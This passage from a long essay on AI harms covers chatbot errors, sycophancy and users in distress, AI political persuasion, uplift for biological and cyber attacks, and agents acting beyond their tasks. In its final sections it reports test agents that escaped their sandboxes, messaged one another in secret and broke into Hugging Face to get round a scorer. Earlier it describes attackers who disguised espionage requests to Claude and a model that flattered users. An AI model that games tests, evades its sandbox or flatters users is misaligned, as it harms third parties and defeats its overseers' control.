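Public broadcasters compete with these products for an audience, and the EBU openly campaigns for rules on them, so its journalists had a stake in the results. But they also reported an improvement in the BBC's own results, where the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since an earlier round. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the EBU was still citing them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska (2026), in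 *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish research body repeated the study and got similar results.

### Health and public services

Harm is harder to infer from the evidence about health. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues had ChatGPT judge more than 700 claims as true or false. It was right about 80 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and ChatGPT had gained 30 of the 50 points available above that, so the researchers rescaled its score to 60 per cent. When they asked the same question ten times, it sometimes answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

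A patient who asks once sees only one of those answers, with no sign that the next might be the opposite. But judging a claim is a different task from advising a patient, and the study didn't measure whether anyone became ill. Cicek says such systems "just memorize", but his results don't show this, and it conflicts with the experiments in which models combined separate facts.

False answers about public services can do similar harm. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (2026) describes a test in which the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, gave models more than 22,000 prompts and compared their answers with official sources. Many answers were correct, but the models rarely responded with "I don't know". Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the false answer that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's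 name to a child's birth certificate. A parent who believed this could pay for an unnecessary court case.

### Whether frequent errors add up to a serious threat

People make mistakes too, so a chatbot's errors should be compared with those of whatever the user would otherwise have relied on. For a parent who can't afford a lawyer, that may be a neighbour's opinion. These studies mostly don't allow such a comparison. The EBU's journalists graded the assistants' answers but didn't grade news articles by the same rules, and Cicek compared the chatbot's answers with coin tosses.

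The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone catches it. If a chatbot is wrong 20 per cent of the time and users catch nine in ten of its errors, 2 per cent of its answers mislead someone. If its error rate falls to 4 per cent but users trust it more and catch only half of its errors, the share is still 2 per cent. A more accurate chatbot is therefore safer only if users don't become so much less careful that they cancel out the improvement.

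Surveys suggest that users don't check chatbots' answers much. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) puts the share who do so always or often at 4 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. The 4 per cent is a share of all respondents, including people who don't use chatbots for news, so clicking through is probably more common among those who do. Users who click a link also don't necessarily check the claim.

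The reach of these errors is still limited. In the same survey, 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news each week, and 1 per cent called them their main source. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) reports higher use in Britain, at 21 per cent of adults over a month. If a popular model consistently makes the same mistake, it misinforms everybody who asks, not just the readers of one newspaper. The company that runs the model can also correct the mistake for everybody, if somebody reports it.

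On this evidence, false answers already seriously harm some people and waste courts' time, but they haven't been shown to endanger society as a whole. The danger is greatest where no one has a reason to check. An opposing lawyer will look for invented cases, but a parent who asks about a birth certificate has no opponent to check the answer. Errors can also reduce trust in the sources people would use to check them. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

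## Influence on the people who read the answers

A reply can contain no false statement and still do harm, for example by encouraging someone who is about to make a bad decision.

### Training on approval

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, even when this makes their answers less accurate. Researchers call this sycophancy. Preference training encourages it, because people often give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

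In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

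During training, OpenAI scores replies on several criteria, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented figures show how that can happen. Suppose a user wants to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank reply gets 0.7 on the main score and 0.6 on the thumbs score, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs score counts for 20 per cent of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.68 to 0.58. If it counts for 50 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65, so training can produce a model that flatters users even if nobody at the company wants one.

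OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But users' approval is a poor test of whether a model panders to them too much, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the test and trial results instead.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how such replies affect people's judgement by having participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with the other participants, those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on how right they were and about half a point lower on how likely they were to try to repair the relationship. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the difference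 can be attributed to the replies. However, they measured people's intentions just after the chat and not whether anyone apologised in the following week.

The participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its replies higher and were more willing to use it again. So users can't be expected to complain about flattery, and a company that wants them to come back has a commercial reason to keep some of it.

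### Users in distress

Flattery is most dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality or thinking of suicide. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of its users show signs of such trouble in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the total number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which gives these absolute numbers:

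| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows can't be added together. The estimates are also uncertain, because tests for rare conditions produce many false alarms. If one user in 10,000 has a condition and a test is right 99 per cent of the time, the test will flag about a hundred healthy people for every ill one. OpenAI warns that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve.

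The figures show how many vulnerable people read the replies, but not that ChatGPT made anybody ill. In American surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. Many suicidal people will therefore write to a service with hundreds of millions of users, even if it has no effect on them.

OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of unsuitable replies in such conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. The share of suitable replies rose from 77 to 91 per cent on a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company was grading its own product, and the clinicians it hired agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was suitable.

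Long conversations are a particular weakness, since weeks of indulgent replies in the prompt may make another one more likely. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI committed to making its safeguards more reliable in long conversations and admitted that its filters sometimes let messages through because the filters rated them as less serious than they were. OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help a model recognise a risk that only becomes clear over time.

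### Allegations, correlations and causes

The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI later that year. According to their complaint, which Carlini quotes, the boy wrote to ChatGPT that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where somebody would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. They also allege that it later offered to help him write a farewell note. Carlini points out that even refusing to answer would have been better. OpenAI denied responsibility in court and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. In November 2025 other plaintiffs filed seven more suits with similar allegations.

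A complaint gives one side's case, and both sides can quote selectively from months of messages. If the quotations are accurate, they prove that ChatGPT wrote dangerous replies to a child in danger, but not that he would have lived without those replies. A court can hold a company liable for a careless product with less proof of causation than a scientist would require.

In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The people who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided for themselves how long to chat. The correlation could therefore mean that heavy use made people lonely or that lonely people chatted more.

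A chatbot can also help. In another trial that year, researchers at Dartmouth College gave a therapy chatbot they had built to people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, a clearly bigger improvement than among people on a waiting list. But staff supervised the conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about how a general chatbot affects people who use it without supervision.

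A trial with a thousand participants would almost certainly miss a rare effect. If ChatGPT's replies pushed one in 100,000 of the 1.2 million users with suicidal plans towards an attempt, that would be 12 people a week, or about 600 a year, and the trial would probably not detect it. Nor would it detect 600 people steered towards help. Experiments have shown that sycophantic replies distort judgement, but nobody has shown how many deaths or delusions chatbots cause or prevent.

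### Experiments in political persuasion

A sycophantic model strengthens opinions the user already has. Companies and campaigns can also instruct a model to change users' opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of persuasion on 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

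The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's views by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in a chat than in a fixed 200-word text, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the chat's effect remained a month later.

Tailoring an AI's argument to each person, which people often fear will sway voters, made it less than half a point more persuasive on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computation would add 1.6 points. How a company trains its model after pretraining mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

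The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this addition, an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can therefore get persuasive models despite the large companies' safeguards.

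The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which beat storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The more checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it was, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Across the whole study, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it was told to supply information and 78 per cent under other instructions. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of facts it learned well.

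False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. That is only mildly comforting, because nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, so a campaign designed for maximum effect would still spread false claims.

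### Debaters and fundraisers

The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of these debaters were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

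| Persuader | Change in opinion compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

None of the 275 people did better than the AI's average. The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and pace, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. This is some reassurance to anyone who fears that an AI's wording is irresistibly persuasive, but a campaign has no reason to limit its chatbot this way.

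Readers' sense that their partner had lied was also almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised donations by about 7 pence more than a neutral chat did, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21 pence.

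The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could easily be chance. When participants got a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A lasting change of two points from a single 14-minute chat is remarkable, but it is far from controlling what people think.

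### From paid participants to voters

*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a scale from 0 to 100. That was roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. But a change of opinion doesn't necessarily change a vote, since a voter who moves from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump.

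Actions can also respond to different arguments than opinions do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no correlation between how well a chatbot changed opinions and how well it changed behaviour. Opinion experiments may therefore overstate or understate AI's power over an election.

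Real campaigns differ from experiments most in how hard it is to get people's attention, because researchers pay people to read, while a campaign has to find voters willing to talk. In April 2026 a group supporting Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people got a message and just over 10,000, or less than 1 per cent, replied.

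The Wisconsin figures don't show whether the assistant changed any votes, because that would require a comparison with similar voters who got no text. If the conversations won over one in twenty of those who replied, that would be 500 votes, or one for every 2,200 people who got a text. Taylor won easily, so 500 votes wouldn't have mattered, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

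Better-controlled field experiments on older methods give reason to expect small effects. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports that campaign texts raised turnout in the 2018 American midterms by a quarter of a percentage point. In 2024 Thad Kousser and colleagues tested a campaign to increase trust in elections among conservative voters in Texas. Similar messages had worked well in surveys, but AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that the real campaign raised neither turnout nor general confidence in elections.

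Around the vote of November 2024, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californians an AI chatbot with official information about the state's referendums and others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot's users answered detailed questions better than the guide's users, but the chatbot had no clear effect on whether or which way they reported voting. It was built to inform rather than persuade, so a partisan chatbot might have had more effect.

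*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated from simulations that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The main difficulty was getting people to talk to the chatbot. The study concluded that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, but that this could change as models improved or as it became easier to expose people to them.

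Political campaigns are trying to influence voters with chatbots. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes companies that train bots to sound like a candidate, hold conversations with thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants. Rival campaigns can buy the same service, so their efforts may partly cancel out. A company whose chatbot people already consult every day has a much easier task than any campaign, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to start the conversation.

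### GPT-2 and the cost of writing

People feared machine-written propaganda before chatbots were useful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and write spam. The company released larger versions over the following months, and two researchers published a copy of the model in August. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

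The claim was reasonable to test, although many researchers had called the decision a publicity stunt and GPT-2's rambling answers make the alarm seem a little exaggerated today. The predicted harm required only text, people willing to post it and people who would read it, and the claim was based on the idea that machines would make such text almost free.

That part of the forecast came true a few years later. Zhen Sun and colleagues used detection software to estimate the share of machine-written text on three websites. Between January 2022 and October 2024, it rose from about 2 per cent to 37 per cent on Medium, a site for essays, and to 39 per cent on Quora, where people answer each other's questions. On Reddit, a discussion site, it reached only 2.5 per cent. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that about half of newly published web articles were machine-written. The 2 per cent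 detected in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, was probably mostly false alarms. Such errors are far too rare to explain the rise, although newer models may be harder to detect.

Machine-written text can make up a large share of what is published without making up much of what people read. Graphite found that humans still wrote most of the articles in Google's search results. Much of the machine-written text was probably published to attract advertising or fill a company's website, with no political aim.

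People have also used AI to deceive deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations now use it to hold text conversations with members of the public. The best-known American case, the 2024 calls in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, is weak evidence about text because it used an imitation of his voice. OpenAI was right that people would misuse text generators, but it was early. It also seems to have overestimated how much the cost of writing had limited propagandists, who still have to get the attention of readers with opinions of their own.

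The same limit applies to honest campaigners. According to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), AI on a real petition site changed what people wrote but not how well their petitions did.

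## Help for people who intend harm

When someone asks a chatbot for help with a poisoning or a break-in, the harm depends on whether that person can do what the answer describes, whereas propaganda works only if its readers believe it.

### What an answer can contribute

Someone planning a biological or chemical attack has to choose a substance or organism, get the materials, make enough of it, keep it stable and release it where people will be exposed to it. Text can help with planning and with working out why a step failed, but it can't supply equipment or practical skill. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. Its nerve gas killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its attempts to spread disease failed.

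A computer attack consists mostly of text, such as commands, programs and deceptive messages. A chatbot can explain a flaw in a program or draft a message for the attacker to send. An agent can also run the commands, read the error messages and try something else.

Carlini (2025) points out in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that a plan that needs several kinds of expertise usually needs several people, and any of them may refuse or go to the police. If each of four accomplices has a one-in-five chance of doing so, the plan survives only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). A model could remove this obstacle by supplying the accomplices' expertise, which would let the attacker work alone.

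### Uplift and test scores

Researchers call a model's contribution uplift. In its simplest form:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the other means available

If 30 out of 100 people succeed at a task with a model, and 25 out of 100 succeed with search engines, textbooks and videos, the uplift is five percentage points. An exam about the same task doesn't measure this uplift, even if the model scores 90 per cent, because the exam has no comparison group. A search engine might have led people to most of the same answers.

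*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why test scores can mislead. Experts write the questions for biology tests in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The tests also leave out manual work, such as keeping a sample free of contamination.

A little help from a model could still matter if the harm were large enough. Suppose 100 people a year tried to start an epidemic, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding. On average, one would succeed every 100 years. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely, the average gap would shrink to about 71 years, and it would shrink further if the model led more people to try.

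### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous answers.

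The tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The core tasks were, in order, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

| | With AI | Internet only | Uplift in percentage points |
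|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, researchers' assumption when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% | 21.6 |
| Core sequence, forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% | 15.0 |
| Core sequence, result | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.5 |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence, so chance could easily hide a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate is 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could be between about 2 and 17 per cent. The researchers calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

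They then pooled the results of all five tasks, a calculation they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could moderately reduce the chance of success, have no effect, or more than double it. Other results also showed signs of a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

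The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

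The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately. But the models used are now old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

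Hardly anyone in either group finished, so the trial is good evidence that chatbots had not turned novices into competent virologists by mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about someone with a year of laboratory training, who could recognise bad suggestions and use good ones.

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic assesses help with existing chemical and biological weapons separately from help with novel ones, which could do more damage than any past attack. In June 2026 it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons.

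This is consistent with the trial, because a well-resourced group has skills and equipment that the novices lacked. The evidence is also of different kinds: the trial compared people with and without AI, while Anthropic judged its own product. A company that sells a model has reasons to play down its dangers, so this admission deserves some weight, but it doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed. There is even less public evidence on chemical weapons, and the novices' results can't make up for that because making a chemical takes different skills from growing cells.

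### Models that carry out the attack

For computer attacks, a test of the model alone is more informative about uplift. If an unskilled person has almost no chance of breaking into a network himself but can ask an agent to do it with a single request, the uplift is roughly the agent's success rate.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in May 2026 that the newest models were ahead of the trend since 2024 on its hacking tasks. In September it published results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In a simulation, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had asked for this attack, but a criminal could ask for one. An ordinary customer would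 get less help because the filters would be on.

OpenAI reached a similar view of Astra. On 1 September 2026, it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for computer security. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, that level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had treated a new model as "High", the level below, for the first time, and only as a precaution.

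Real attackers had started using agents before that. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic gave outsiders few technical details they could use to check its account. Claude's share of the work also doesn't show whether the group needed it, since a skilled state group might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, more slowly and with more staff.

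### Cheaper attacks

Carlini expects cheap models to help criminals even if the models never become very good at hacking. His main example is phishing tailored to one person, such as a message that seems to come from the victim's boss. This works better than a mass email, but somebody has to research each victim, so criminals mostly reserve it for rich targets.

As an invented example, suppose it costs a fraudster $200 in working time to research a victim and write to her. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and brings in $5,000, the average return is $50, so he loses money. If a model does the same job for $1, the fraud is profitable even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The success rate has fallen, so the uplift formula gives a negative number, but far more people will receive such messages and lose money. For crimes that people can repeat cheaply, the number of attempts therefore matters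 as much as the success rate. Carlini also worries that criminals could train a model to write more successful phishing messages, much as companies train chatbots to write replies that users like.

Reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) fit this expectation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers connect a model to ordinary hacking tools, and the model plans steps, examines the results and adapts the next attempt. The NCSC said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. It had earlier predicted that by 2027 AI tools would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

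It is hard to tell how large the rise is, because the NCSC's last reporting year ended in August, just before the rise began. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents started in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of a valid account, a flaw in a public-facing program, or a flaw in a remote-access service.

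### The attack on Britain's welfare ministry

On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, the British ministry that pays pensions and benefits, announced in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) that it had taken some online services offline after a "cyber incident". A day later, ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported that the ministry had confirmed a deliberate attack.

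The prime minister, Andy Burnham, discussed the attack before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that Burnham first said the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was confirming the use of AI. The same day, his office said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI.

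The government did not say whether AI had advised human hackers or carried out the attack itself. It also did not name a suspect or the agency that made the assessment. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI involvement, because hackers used fast automated programs long before language models existed. Investigators may have better evidence that they can't publish, but for now the case shows only that the government believes AI played a part.

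The harm also seems limited so far. The Department for Work and Pensions said that regular payments had continued and that it had no evidence of customer data loss. It later restored the online platform for Universal Credit, a benefit that millions of people claim. In a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026), a minister said the department had not estimated the cost.

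### Refusals and restricted access

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many run separate filters that check prompts and answers. Carlini doubts that refusals can solve the problem. People keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Even a model without this weakness couldn't distinguish honest users from criminals who ask the same question. For example, someone protecting a laptop and a blackmailer attacking a victim's computer may both ask how to encrypt every file and leave no readable copies. A model that refused every question with a possible criminal use would be useless to honest people, including those who defend computers.

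The espionage case shows the same difficulty. According to Anthropic, the attackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. A model has only the current prompt to go on, but a company can look for suspicious patterns across thousands of requests. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts.

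Companies can also check people's identities before giving them access. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. Anthropic makes organisations apply for access to Mythos 5.2. These restrictions give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get equally good tools.

Restrictions on access protect people only while the restricted models are clearly better than the open ones, and that time may be short. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that, according to the NCSC, the attackers behind the recent rise in AI-guided cyberattacks use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers adapt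 and retrain open models for their own purposes. Once someone has downloaded a model's parameters, its maker can't cut off access, and further training can remove the model's refusals.

In biology and chemistry, governments and suppliers can also control the materials. Many companies that make DNA to order, for example, check their customers and the sequences they request. These checks work regardless of which model, if any, the customer has used.

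### Whether public information makes the danger imaginary

Many people object that a chatbot can only repeat what is already in libraries and on the internet. Carlini mentions research by the think tank RAND that supports this objection. It found that the models of the time gave no more help with planning a biological attack than internet access did. The laboratory trial also supports the objection, at least for the core sequence.

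The usual reply to this objection is that having information is different from being able to use it. The internet group in the trial had eight weeks, a laboratory and nearly everything published on the subject, and 93 per cent of them still failed. A good tutor who found the relevant page, adapted it to the student's equipment and explained each failure might have helped many of them without revealing anything secret. The models of mid-2025 were evidently not very good tutors for this work. The objection was therefore roughly right about novices using those models, but it gives no reason to expect the same of later models.

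The objection that anyone can look up harmful information is already weak for computer attacks. The flaws that attackers exploited in the autumn of 2026 were publicly known, but an agent looks for the flaw and tries to exploit it on thousands of machines, so the attacker doesn't have to read about it.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can also use models to find flaws, and they have the advantage of examining their own code first. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a British government project, DROMOS, that used advanced models to search government code and found hundreds of potential flaws in its pilot.

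Somebody then has to check each one and repair it without breaking the service. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC explains why defenders can't automate as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if his agent crashes a server, but a defender whose agent crashes a hospital's server has caused the damage he was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore expects the threat from AI-assisted attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up, unless defenders change their approach. He suggests they start by automating low-risk actions, such as advising a person who then decides what to do.

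Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expects a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blames flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a huge scale. Some remedies are cheap, such as replacing default passwords and installing security updates. Others are slow and expensive, especially in the energy industry, where some old control systems were never meant to be connected to the internet and may not accept updates.

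## Actions nobody asked for, and the claim of human extinction

The hackers who used Claude in 2025 chose their own targets. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Some people see the break-in as a small version of the loss of control they fear, while others see it as a badly secured test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

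OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack. Each of the 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it has to use to break in and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

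Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of them. But the agents rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat. They also found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents also compromised some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

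Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They used AI models to help examine about 1,300 records of agents' actions and working text. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task. But they had read a paper about the test, and wrote that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any string they had got by cheating. They attacked another company to get round this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their strings.

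METR reports that agents recognised in their working text that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* suggests honouring by name one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

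### Warnings before the attack

Similar behaviour had appeared two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get onto the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in a shared system: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to add their own.

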